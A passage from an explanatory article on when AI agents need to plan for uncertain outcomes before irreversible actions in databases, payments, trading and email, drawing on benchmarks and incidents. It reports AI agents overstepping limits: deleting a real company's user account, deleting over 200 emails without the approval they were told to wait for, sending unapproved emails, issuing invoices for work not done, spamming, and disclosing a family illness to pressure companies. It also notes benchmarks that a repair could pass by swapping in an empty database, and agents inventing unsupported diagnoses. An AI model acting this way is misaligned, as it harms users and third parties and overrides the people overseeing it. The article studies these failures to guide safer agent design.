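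Recognizing that a system is live doesn't always keep a model from harming it, either. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, because the company's name nearly matched the fictional company's, and deleted a user's account. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the target from about 69% to 23%.

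These rates don't measure how often an agent will damage a database in ordinary work, because Anthropic had instructed the models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that its released models have. Newer models also did better in simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, where Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The results are more useful for deciding where to put a check. An agent should use a trusted source to confirm which system it is working on just before a destructive action, because its earlier reasoning may have misidentified the system.

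### Outages cost money by the minute

An outage that leaves the data intact is a trade-off rather than a dead end, unless the goal includes a deadline. On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway's account, causing a platform-wide outage. According to Railway, Google restored access to the account 19 minutes after the first failed checks. No AI agent caused this outage, but an agent could cause a similar one by changing the wrong setting.

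Suppose an online shop is down. Restarting its database takes 2 minutes and fixes the fault 60% of the time. Finding the cause takes 20 minutes and always leads to a repair. If the agent restarts the database first, the expected time is 2 + 0.4 × 20, or 10 minutes. A planner that assumes the restart will work therefore makes the right choice, and a failed restart adds only 2 minutes to the outage.

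Now suppose the quick repair is to delete the database's volume and rebuild it from a backup. It takes the same time and works equally often, but the backup has a 1% chance of being unusable. If the data is worth $500,000, this risk adds an expected loss of $5,000. The quick repair still saves 10 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile only if the outage costs more than $500 a minute.

Under time pressure, people may skip the step that would reveal this risk, such as testing the backup.

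### How often do repairs make things worse?

Several 2026 benchmarks test whether agents can repair faults in cloud systems, but they reveal more about ineffective repairs than about harmful ones. *Incident-Arena* (2026) compares earlier benchmarks and finds that some accept a repair if every service is running afterwards. An agent could pass such a test by replacing a damaged database with an empty one. *Incident-Arena* fails any repair that goes beyond its permitted scope. It also checks repairs while users' requests continue or after the affected service restarts, which can expose repairs that worked only briefly.

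Its survey of other benchmarks suggests that agents often act on a guess. In Cloud-OpsBench, agents identified the correct cause of a fault 76% of the time but scored 38% on a measure of whether the evidence supported their diagnosis. In ORCA-bench, the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. An agent that treats an unsupported diagnosis as certain may change a healthy part of the system.

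*SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents over a long period in which new faults keep appearing. The agents repaired almost none of them. Two of the more active agents took 69 and 68 actions, and nearly half of each agent's actions addressed no current fault. Runbook, the most active method, took 179 actions, of which only 4 reached a fault that was later repaired.

Useless repairs matter because small risks add up over many actions. Runbook took about 45 actions for each one that reached a repaired fault. If each action had an independent 1% chance of causing lasting damage, the chance of lasting damage over 45 actions would be about 36%.

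*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) reports a safety measure called FRR, where lower is better. A language model without a safety layer resolved 72.4% of incidents and had an FRR of 21.4%. Two methods that kept a single overall measure of risk below a limit had FRRs of 13.2% and 14.2%. Another method referred nearly half of its decisions to a person and still had an FRR of 13.8%, so it matters which actions the agent refers, not only how many.

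### The verdict by type of action

Suppose the goal is to keep a service working without losing its users' data. The table shows when an agent can plan for one outcome.

| Action | What can go wrong | Way back | Is one outcome enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs or data | The query slows the service | Stop the query | Yes |
| Restarting a service | The outage lasts longer | Repair the service | Usually, if the extra outage is cheap |
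| Adding servers | The bill grows | Remove the servers | Yes, within a spending limit |
| Changing data in an open transaction | The wrong records change | Roll back | Yes, until the commit |
| Committing a deletion | Records disappear from replicas too | A recent backup or point-in-time recovery | Only if somebody has tested the recovery |
| Switching to a replica | The newest changes may be missing | The original machine, if it survives | No, compare the possible loss with a longer outage |
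| Deleting a volume, or running a reset or destroy command | Data and backups disappear together | Copies stored elsewhere | No |

Whether these systems are probabilistically interesting can depend on the agent's access. If its token works only in staging, and staging contains nothing valuable, deleting a volume there is as harmless as discarding a container. If the token also works in production, the agent has to verify the target before each deletion.

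*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) similarly divides repairs into low-risk and high-risk actions. It recommends that the agent propose an action and that the surrounding system decide whether to allow it. No expected benefit can make up for failing a mandatory safety check. This rule suits volume deletion, because the agent can usually leave the volume alone and ask somebody. It suits switching to a replica less well, since losing a few seconds of changes may be much less harmful than another hour offline.

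## Are payments and trading probabilistically interesting?

Recovering a mistaken payment usually requires the cooperation of the payee or a bank, because the money is now in somebody else's account. By contrast, a company that loses a database can restore it from a backup without anyone else's agreement. The risk in trading is different: an agent that loses all its money can't make another trade, though a single bad trade rarely has that effect.

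### How final is a payment?

A payment reaches settlement finality when it becomes unconditional and the payment system will no longer reverse it. After that, only the payee can return the money. How soon a payment becomes final depends on the payment method.

| Method | How the payer can get the money back | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Card | A refund from the seller, or a chargeback, in which the payer's bank reverses a disputed payment | Usually about four months for a chargeback |
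| US bank transfer through the ACH network | The sender's bank can try to reverse a duplicate or a wrong amount | Five banking days |
| Wire or instant transfer | The payee agrees to return it | The bank can't reverse it after settlement, often within seconds |
| Cryptocurrency | The payee agrees to return it | Nobody can reverse it once the network has confirmed it, often within an hour |

A refund is a compensation, a later action that makes up for an earlier one without restoring the exact earlier state. The payer may lose a fee and goes without the money until the refund arrives. If rent is due before then, the refund may come too late.

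Suppose an agent has to pay a $1,000 invoice, and there is a 1% chance that a fraudster has replaced the payee's details. Confirming the details by phone takes $5 worth of time. If the agent pays by card and a successful dispute would take $30 worth of work, the expected loss from skipping the call is 30 cents. If the agent pays in cryptocurrency, the expected loss is $10, so the call is worthwhile only in that case.

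A company with plenty of money can pay the invoice again if it loses the $1,000, so the loss isn't a dead end. If the company has only $1,000, it can't pay again, and the task is probabilistically interesting.

### When a payment request gets no reply

An agent can also pay the right company too often:

1. The agent asks a payment company to pay a $1,000 invoice.
2. The payment company makes the payment and sends a confirmation.
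3. The connection drops, so the confirmation never arrives.
4. The agent assumes that the payment failed and sends a new request.
5. The payee receives another $1,000.

The agent can't tell this from a case in which its first request got lost. Suppose 1% of requests get lost on the way to the payment company, and 1% of the replies get lost on the way back. The chance that a request with no reply has nevertheless led to a payment is

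(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.5

An agent that makes 1,000 payments a month would get no reply to about 20 of them. If it retried each one, it would pay about 10 invoices twice.

The retry formula doesn't apply here because it assumes that a failed attempt changes nothing. Assuming that the payment worked is no better, since it would leave about half of those 20 invoices unpaid. The agent could ask the payment company what happened, but a payment still in progress may not show up yet.

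An idempotency key removes the problem. It is a unique label that the agent attaches to its request, and the payment company stores it with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the company returns the stored result instead of paying again. The agent can therefore safely retry until it gets a reply. With the loss rates above, that takes 1.02 attempts on average, so planning for one outcome works again.

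But the agent has to use the same key each time. If it restarts the task and generates a new key, the payment company will treat the request as a new payment. It is safer for the surrounding program to derive the key from something fixed, such as the invoice number, than for the model to invent one. Payment companies may also discard keys after a time, such as 24 hours.

A key works with only one payment company. If an agent gets no reply from one company and pays through another, it can still pay twice. Replanning makes this mistake more likely, because it is natural to try a different route when the first seems to have failed.

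Cryptocurrency networks have a similar safeguard. An agent can send the same signed transaction several times, and the network will accept it only once. If the agent signs a new transaction for the same payment, it may pay twice.

Keys don't protect against a wrong amount or a wrong payee. They only ensure that the agent makes that mistake once.

### Spending limits and signed mandates

In 2025, several companies introduced rules for payments by agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has users sign "mandates" that state what an agent may buy. The Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe uses payment tokens that are each limited to one seller and a set amount.

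Neither of these makes a final payment reversible. A spending limit reduces the possible loss, so less checking is worthwhile. If a token can spend at most $200 and a check costs $5, the check is worth making only if the chance of a total loss is above 2.5%.

Signed mandates mainly affect disputes. If the mandate allowed one plane ticket and the agent bought two, the user has good evidence for a refund. But if the agent bought a ticket for the wrong day and the mandate allowed it, the seller can show that the user authorized the purchase. A chargeback may then be harder to win than without the mandate.

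Liability matters for the same reason. If a bank has to reimburse the user, the user can recover from a mistake even if nobody can get the money back from the payee. But users who gave an agent access to their account may find it hard to argue that the agent's payments were unauthorized.

### Ruin and the size of a bet

A trader who regrets buying something can usually sell it at the current price, less fees. Most trading decisions are therefore trade-offs between possible gains and losses. The dead end is ruin, which means having too little money left to keep trading.

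Suppose you have $100 and can bet repeatedly on something that has a 60% chance of happening. You gain the amount you staked if you win and lose it otherwise. A planner that assumes the most likely outcome expects to win every bet, so it stakes everything each time. Its chance of still having money after ten bets is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Little and Thiébaux's condition requires a goal. If the goal is to turn $100 into $200, a single bet of $100 succeeds 60% of the time. Betting $20 at a time until you have either $200 or nothing succeeds 88% of the time, and betting $10 at a time succeeds 98%. You can reach the goal with any of these bet sizes, but larger bets are more likely to lose you everything, so this problem is probabilistically interesting.

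Small bets help only because the odds are in your favour. If each bet had a 40% chance of winning, a single $100 bet would double your money 40% of the time, while repeated $20 bets would do so only 12% of the time. Unless you needed to double your money, it would be better not to bet.

Investors often want their money to grow over many bets rather than reach a fixed target. In 1956 John Kelly worked out how much to stake for the fastest long-run growth. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give the formula for a bet that either wins or loses:

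f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Here f is the share of your wealth to stake, p is the chance of winning, and r is the profit per dollar staked if you win. For the 60% bet, r is 1 and f is 0.2, so you stake 20% of your wealth each time.

Each bet multiplies your wealth by some number. Adding the logarithms of those numbers gives the growth over many bets, so the average logarithm measures how fast wealth typically grows. With a 20% stake, it is

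0.6 · ln 1.2 + 0.4 · ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

or about 2% per bet. The table shows what happens to $100 with other stakes. "Typical wealth" is the median, so half of all bettors end up with at least that much.

| Share staked | Log growth per bet | Typical wealth after 100 bets | Expected wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $450 | $724 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $749 | $5,050 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $78 | $220,000 |
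| 50% | −3.4% | $3 | $1.4 million |
| 100% | Minus infinity | $0 | $8.3 billion |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, because each dollar you bet gains 20 cents on average. A planner that maximizes expected money therefore stakes everything, just like a planner that assumes it will win. Unlike the second planner, it considers every outcome and its probability. It goes broke because its objective lets a tiny chance of an enormous fortune outweigh almost certain ruin. So an agent can go broke even if it considered the possibility of losing.

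A poor forecast can have a similar effect. If you think the 60% bet has a 70% chance of winning, the formula gives a stake of 40%, and betting that much slowly shrinks your money. Careful gamblers allow for this by staking only a fraction of the formula's amount. Grady and colleagues mention Bill Benter, who did this with a computer-based system for betting on horse races in Hong Kong.

### Agents that bet

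Grady and colleagues tested five language models on English football's 2023–24 Premier League season. Each model started with the equivalent of £100,000 and had past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds. It could write its own forecasting software, and had to place at least one bet, of as little as a penny, on every match day. They ran each model five times.

Every model lost money on average. The losses ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything.

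Grady and colleagues mainly blame poor forecasts, because the models' probabilities were less accurate than those implied by the odds. The bookmakers also kept a margin of about 5%. A bettor who can't forecast better than the bookmaker should stake as little as possible, and one GPT-5.4 run did switch to penny bets after recognizing this. Many models' methods had been profitable in tests on past seasons. The models planned as if those profits would continue, so they often failed to plan for their forecasts being wrong.

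Badly sized bets made the losses worse. One Kimi K2.5 run accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match. Nearly every model discussed Kelly's method, but nine runs used neither it nor any other principled method to size their bets. Seven runs included code for the Kelly stake that the agent never used when it bet. Tang and colleagues found a similar gap between what models know about risk and what they do as agents. Newer models may do better, since the tests date from April 2026.

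*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six small or older models on a task that needed little forecasting. The models played a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% of the stake on average. Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. Kelly's formula gives a negative stake for this bet, which means you shouldn't play.

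When the stake was always $10, the models went bankrupt in at most 3% of games. When they could choose any stake from $5 to $100, the bankruptcy rate was between 5% and 72%, depending on the model. In another test of the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 5% when it chose one stake and kept it, but 85% when it could choose again each round. With a fixed stake, however, the model usually stopped after its first loss, and in many games it never bet.

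Not knowing the odds can't fully explain these results, because some prompts stated the odds, and a model that didn't know them would have been equally uninformed whether or not it chose its own stakes. The objective seems to have mattered. Letting models choose their stakes led to fewer extra bankruptcies when they were told to maximize expected value, but not when they were told to maximize the final balance. Every bet here loses money on average, so maximizing expected money protects the player, which it didn't do with the 60% bet.

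In a related experiment with three losing gambles, asking models to set their own targets raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models also chose the riskiest gamble more often, which can make sense for reaching a target, just as a single large bet was the best way to double your money when the chance of winning was 40%. But the models raised their targets in nearly half of these games, so pursuing a fixed target doesn't fully explain the losses.

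### Agents that trade

In the first season of Alpha Arena, which ended in November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money without human help. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that they traded cryptocurrency derivatives using only numerical data, with no news.

Traders often use such contracts to take positions larger than the money they have. If a position is ten times as large as the trader's stake, a 10% fall in price wipes out the stake. The exchange closes the position before the loss grows further, so the trader gains nothing if the price recovers an hour later.

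ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four models lost money. It lists GPT-5's balance as the lowest, at $4,126, but the loss reported in Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* implies a balance of $3,733.

Benzinga reports that in early runs, agents traded too often and took small gains that fees wiped out. A planner that considers only one outcome can still include a known fee, so this mistake didn't come from ignoring chance. Fees probably don't explain all the losses, since Claude made only 38 trades, compared with Gemini's 238, and still lost at least 31% of its money. The results don't show whether the remaining losses came from bad forecasts, large positions or bad luck.

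HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes six weeks of live currency trading by ten models. Qwen was again among the best, but DeepSeek was now among those with substantial losses. One short season may therefore be weak evidence of a model's trading ability.

### Agents that run businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real and simulated businesses, made a widely used benchmark in which an agent runs a vending machine. In one run of the first version, *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't put any products in the machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, announced that it had closed the business, and then complained about "unauthorized" fees. The agent treated a setback as final even though the business was still running.

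Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year. An agent starts with $500 and goes bankrupt if it fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the instructions stress that payments are irreversible. The agent can easily guard against bankruptcy, since three weeks of fees cost $42.

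By September 2026, the best model was GPT-6 Astra, which finished with about $15,500 on average over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs found that the best models kept working steadily all year and got good prices from suppliers. The gap may therefore have more to do with finding good deals than with avoiding ruin.

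*AutoVend* (2026) tests agents on a network of vending machines where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule-based method of stock control. An agent can lose money on stock by ignoring variation in demand or by forecasting average demand badly, and the ranking doesn't separate the two.

Real businesses can fail in more ways. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that Claude ran in Anthropic's office in 2025. The shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded Claude to sell tungsten cubes far below cost, and Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire the agent. Claude had been told that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, according to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*. But selling a cube below cost loses money for certain, so the problem was that customers had learned how to influence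 Claude, not chance. A later version with newer models and better tools made a profit, though people could still manipulate it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

A Gemini-based agent called Mona began running a café in Stockholm in April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month, the agent had spent more than $16,000 and brought in $5,700. Some of the spending was on setup, but the agent also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, which runs the experiment, suggested that it forgot orders once they dropped out of its context. An agent that forgets an order can place it again, just as it can after missing a payment confirmation. A permanent list of orders would help with that, but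 not with a lack of customers. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days in November.

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) gives the clearest example of a poor objective. Seven agents each had $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done, which Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled. Grok 4.5 sent unwanted emails to job seekers whose addresses it had collected online. An agent that predicted people's reactions perfectly might still have sent the invoices if a few people were likely to pay and its objective counted only money.

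Andon Labs set stricter rules for a similar test that began on November 30, 2026. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that three models each ran five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. They couldn't contact strangers to make sales, and they had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

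| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

These losses exclude the cost of running the models. The largest loss at any one business was $503, so none of them ran out of money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing. That strategy may be sensible over 77 hours, but it can't build a business.

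All 12 sales came from Google advertisements. Claude Fable 5.2 sold something to 1.7% of the people who clicked, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Its average sale brought in $63, so a click was worth at most $1.08, even if filling the order cost nothing. An agent that expected a rate of 4% would have valued a click at $2.54 and could easily have overpaid. A longer test would give the agent time to correct this forecasting error.

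Gemini 4 Neon came closest to planning for one outcome, because it promised customers things it didn't yet have. When refunds are easy, a promise the agent can't keep usually does little harm, but a refund wouldn't be enough for a customer who needs a printed programme for a funeral the next day.

### Which actions need more than one outcome?

Payments are probabilistically interesting when they are final and the agent can't afford to lose the money. Trading is probabilistically interesting whenever a position can ruin the agent and a smaller one would still let it reach its goal.

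| Action | Is one outcome enough? |
|---|---|
| Buying something by card | Usually, if a refund would arrive in time |
| Repeating a payment request with the same idempotency key | Yes, while the key is still valid |
| Repeating a payment request without a key | No, find out what happened to the first one |
| Sending a final payment to a new payee | No, confirm the details or send a small test payment first |
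| Ordering ordinary stock | Usually, if the agent records its orders and keeps enough cash for its fixed costs |
| Making a small trade without borrowed money | No, but the average result after fees is usually enough |
| Making a large trade or one with borrowed money | No, the agent needs the probabilities and a limit on its losses |

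## Is email probabilistically interesting?

In a shell, deleting files is dangerous and copying them is usually harmless, but in a mailbox the risks are roughly reversed. A deleted email normally stays in a bin for weeks, and the other people who sent or received it still have their own copies. Sending an email gives someone else a copy, and the sender can't take it back once the recipient has read it.

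Suppose for now that each recipient has a fixed chance of reading a message, replying to it or passing it on, whatever the agent does. This leaves out people who act strategically or plant instructions in their emails.

### Common actions and how long you can undo them

Suppose the goal is to handle a user's mail without losing anything they need or telling anybody something that person shouldn't know.

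| Action | Nominal outcome | Bad outcome | Undo window | Safer action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | The right person reads it | The address belongs to somebody with a similar name | At most 30 seconds in Gmail | Leave a draft |
| Replying to all | Everybody on the thread needs the answer | An outsider on the thread reads a private detail | As for sending | Reply only to the sender |
| Forwarding | The new reader sees the latest message | They also see the older messages underneath | As for sending | Copy the relevant part into a new email |
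| Attaching a file | The recipient gets the right file | It is the wrong file, or it has a hidden sheet | As for sending | Share a link that you can switch off |
| Deleting in bulk | Only junk disappears | So does something the user needs | 30 days in Gmail, or none if the agent empties the bin | Archive instead |
| Unsubscribing | Advertisements stop | Notices from a school or bank stop too | You can subscribe again, but may have missed something | Move the emails to a folder |
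| Changing a filter | Newsletters skip the inbox | Wanted emails vanish unseen | You can remove the filter, but deleted emails stay in the bin for only 30 days | Label emails without deleting them |

Gmail's Undo Send works by holding the message for up to 30 seconds before sending it. An agent that sends mail through an API usually doesn't get this delay. Even if it does, somebody has to notice the mistake in time, and an agent that didn't check the address before sending is unlikely to check it just afterwards. Saving the message as a draft gives the same chance to catch a mistake, without the time limit. Outlook can recall a delivered message, but only if the recipient belongs to the same organization.

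A bad filter keeps repeating its mistake as new messages arrive. If it deletes one wanted email a day and the user notices after 90 days, the bin still holds the last 30, but the other 60 are gone. If the filter had moved them to a folder, the user could recover all 90.

Many messages carry little risk even though they are permanent, like the email to a customer that Anthropic uses as its example of an irreversible action. In Anthropic's study, which grouped similar actions, Claude's estimates for automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7 out of 10 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy.

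### Why a disclosure is a special kind of dead end

Most of the dead ends so far involved losing something, such as photos or money. After a disclosure, the user still has the information, but somebody else has it too.

You can describe this by including in the state a list of the people who know a certain fact. Sending an email can add names to the list, but nothing the agent does afterwards can remove one. If the goal requires that a particular person not know the fact, the agent can no longer achieve it once that person reads the email. Restoring a backup of the mailbox doesn't help, because the person still knows the fact.

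*Can You Undo It?* gives three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded the state in full, the agent must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. Restoring a private file from a backup can meet all three. An email that an outsider has read fails the last one. The paper therefore puts deliberately sending content to outsiders in its most severe class, even if the sender can delete the message later.

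Sometimes the user can make leaked information useless, as with a password but not a medical diagnosis. If an agent emails a password to the wrong person, the user can change it. The recipient still knows the old password, but the user can again achieve the goal of keeping strangers out of the account, provided that nobody has used the password yet.

Trying to delete the evidence can do further damage. *Agents of Chaos*, a collection of case studies, describes an agent that tried to keep something confidential but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its whole email program instead, without properly checking that the information was gone. Even a successful deletion would have removed only the copies the agent could reach.

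### Deleted inboxes and unwanted messages

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected her main inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. She had told it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It deleted more than 200 emails anyway, according to TechBriefly (2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it (Fortune, 2026).

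The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's explanation that her much larger real inbox filled the model's context, so the program condensed the session. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* adds that her instruction to wait for approval was lost when this happened. If this is right, the weeks of testing were poor evidence of how the agent would handle her real inbox, because the test inbox was too small to cause the failure.

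If the deleted emails went to the bin, Yue had weeks to restore them. An agent that lost the same instruction while holding 200 draft replies might have sent them all, and she could have recalled few, if any.

An assistant that sends an email without asking can lose the user's trust, even if the email is harmless. Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that an assistant called Instinct had done this from her account. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*, the email was innocuous, but she no longer trusted the assistant and disconnected it from her email. The company behind Instinct later made changes to prevent some actions of this kind.

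A more dramatic story from September 2026 is much less certain. Screenshots appeared to show ChatGPT saying it had emailed the FBI from a user's Gmail account without being asked. A post about them got more than 8 million views, but IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) found no independent evidence that anyone had received such an email.

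Agents can also send unwanted messages because they don't give up. In October 2026, the testing company Vals AI had six assistants pursue a £350 train refund after the 28-day claim deadline had passed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* that one contacted a British MP's office 50 times, and one told five companies about an illness in the user's family to pressure them.

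If the train company wouldn't make an exception, the refund was impossible from the start. FF-Replan would stop there, but a language-model agent can nearly always think of somebody else to write to, and each time it may disclose something private to another person. Such a disclosure counts as a failure only if the goal includes limits on what the agent may tell people.

### How often do agents write to the wrong person?

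WorkBench, a benchmark of 690 office tasks, counts harmful side effects such as emailing the wrong person. In 2024, GPT-4 caused them in 26% of tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports 1.9% for Claude Fable 5. The benchmark changed in between, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the changes can't explain such a large improvement.

The best models now almost never use wrong addresses. Older models often copied the pattern of a sample address in the tool's instructions, while newer ones look up the real address. Cheaper models still do much worse. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, caused harmful side effects in 29% of tasks. Styles and Miller warn that a real inbox is messier than their simulated one, which has 500 emails. They also warn that models may have seen the tasks in training, because the benchmark has been public since 2024.

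Like deleting the wrong folder, these mistakes produce no error message. In *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), the best of eight models completed 99.7% of its tool calls without an error but passed only 33.5% of the tasks. The benchmark doesn't measure how often agents send unwanted emails, though. Only 2 of its 258 automated checks concern sent messages, and many tasks are about finding information or organizing the mailbox.

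An agent can also send too much information to the right person. Most research on leaks has looked at attackers, but *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents may also expose sensitive information when a user makes a harmless request. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested this in 117 scenarios with no attacker. In one example, the user asks an agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal items from the same shopping list.

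Twelve of the 15 models leaked something in more than half of the scenarios. Goel and Gurevych had searched for scenarios in which other models leaked, so these rates don't apply to everyday use, but the differences between models are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 included all the required information in 81% of scenarios and leaked in 14%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included it in 97% and leaked in 98%. Three simple countermeasures each reduced leaks by at least 33 percentage points in runs where the model attempted the task, and the models also included the required information more often. So the agent could have reached the goal without leaking in many of these scenarios.

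*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants send messages the user hasn't approved. For example, a user might say "see what Dana thinks" about an unfinished draft, either to ask the assistant to send it to Dana or only because they are considering it. In such scenarios, three models with basic instructions contacted somebody without approval in 32% to 55% of runs. In another set of scenarios, they shared private details with the wrong audience in 18% to 38% of runs.

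Olieslagers and colleagues' company sells an assistant that did so in 7% and 9% of runs. They designed both the test and the product, so an independent test could give a less favourable comparison. They also read every violation the graders flagged and judged that only about a third to a half of the three basic models' violations were clear harms.

Their explanation of the improvement is useful whichever assistant is best. With its guardrails on, the assistant still decided to send much the same unwanted emails, for example to a landlord the user was only complaining about, but the guardrails held each message back while the assistant asked the user. Adding them halved the number of runs with a violation, from 20 of 173 to 10 of 172, and the assistant asked hardly any more questions. As in Tang and colleagues' experiment, a separate check before the action prevented mistakes.

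### When asking first is worth the delay

Suppose an agent has to email a document, and there is a 2% chance that it has picked the wrong recipient. Asking the user costs $10, of which $2 is for the interruption and $8 for the delay. Assume that the user always spots a wrong address. If a leak would cost L, asking is worthwhile when

0.02 × L > 10

or when L is more than $500. The costs in the table are invented for illustration.

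| Document | Cost of a leak | Expected loss without asking | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch plans | $5 | $0.10 | No |
| Price quote | $500 | $10 | Either |
| Contract | $2,000 | $40 | Yes |
| Everyone's salaries | $100,000 | $2,000 | Yes |

A nominal-outcome planner sends all four documents immediately. If the goal requires that nobody else see them, a planner that maximizes the probability of reaching the goal asks about all four, including the lunch plans.

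If the wrong recipient works for the same company, the sender may be able to recall the message. If half of such messages are still unread when somebody notices the mistake, the expected loss for the contract falls to $20, so asking is still worthwhile.

The agent itself can often do better by checking the address. If comparing it with the recipient's earlier emails takes a few seconds and reduces the chance of a mistake to 0.2%, the expected loss for the contract is $4. It is then no longer worth asking about the contract, but it is still worth asking about the salaries, where the expected loss is $200.

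The 2% is probably too high for a strong model with a clear request, since WorkBench's 1.9% covers every kind of harmful action. It could be too low for a cheaper model or for a user with three contacts called Chris.

Asking is also less worthwhile if most of the questions are unnecessary. In Olieslagers and colleagues' test, when the answer was always yes, the user replied to the researchers' assistant an average of 0.42 times per task, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 times for the basic models. A user who gets many such questions may start approving them without reading them. If the user spots only half of the wrong addresses, asking is worthwhile only when a leak would cost more than $1,000.

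A deadline makes the choice harder. Suppose the user loses a $5,000 deal unless the contract arrives within an hour, and there is a 70% chance that the user answers in time. Waiting costs nothing until the deadline, so asking costs only the $2 interruption.

| What the agent does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Sends the contract immediately | 0.02 × $2,000 = $40 |
| Asks and waits for an answer | $2 + 0.3 × $5,000 = $1,502 |
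| Asks, and sends it at the last minute if there is no answer | $2 + 0.3 × $40 = $14 |

An agent that assumes the user will answer may not prepare for silence and could lose the deal. The best policy here includes a plan for both possibilities.

### When can an agent just send it?

A mailbox is probabilistically interesting if it holds anything confidential and the agent can send messages, because the agent can usually reduce the risk of a leak by checking or asking first. If the agent can only read, label and write drafts, it can almost always plan for one outcome.

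| Action | Is one outcome enough? |
|---|---|
| Reading, labelling, archiving or drafting | Yes |
| Sending a routine message to a regular contact | Yes |
| Sending something confidential | No, check the address, and ask if a leak could cost more than the delay justifies |
| Replying to all | Only if everybody on the thread may know everything in the reply |
| Forwarding or attaching | No, read the whole thread or open the file first |
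| Deleting in bulk | Usually, if the emails go to a bin and the user checks it in time |
| Emptying the bin | No |
| Unsubscribing | Yes for advertising, but ask about anything from a bank, school or employer |
| Adding a filter that labels emails | Yes |
| Adding a filter that deletes or forwards emails | No, try it on old emails first and show the user which ones it catches |

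## What if other people, not chance, decide the outcome?

The email examples and Little and Thiébaux's conditions both treat other people's reactions as chance. In the formula for an avoidable dead end, the probability of each next state, Pr(s′ | s, a), depends only on the current state and the action. This suits a slipping gripper, because the chance of a slip doesn't depend on what the robot plans to do next. But a supplier, a customer or a fraudster can find out what the planner intends, and may behave differently as a result.

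Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that MDP theory does not allow for other people who adapt. It treats them as part of the environment and their behaviour as fixed. Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error, still makes this assumption, according to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

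### Reacting to actions and reacting to policies

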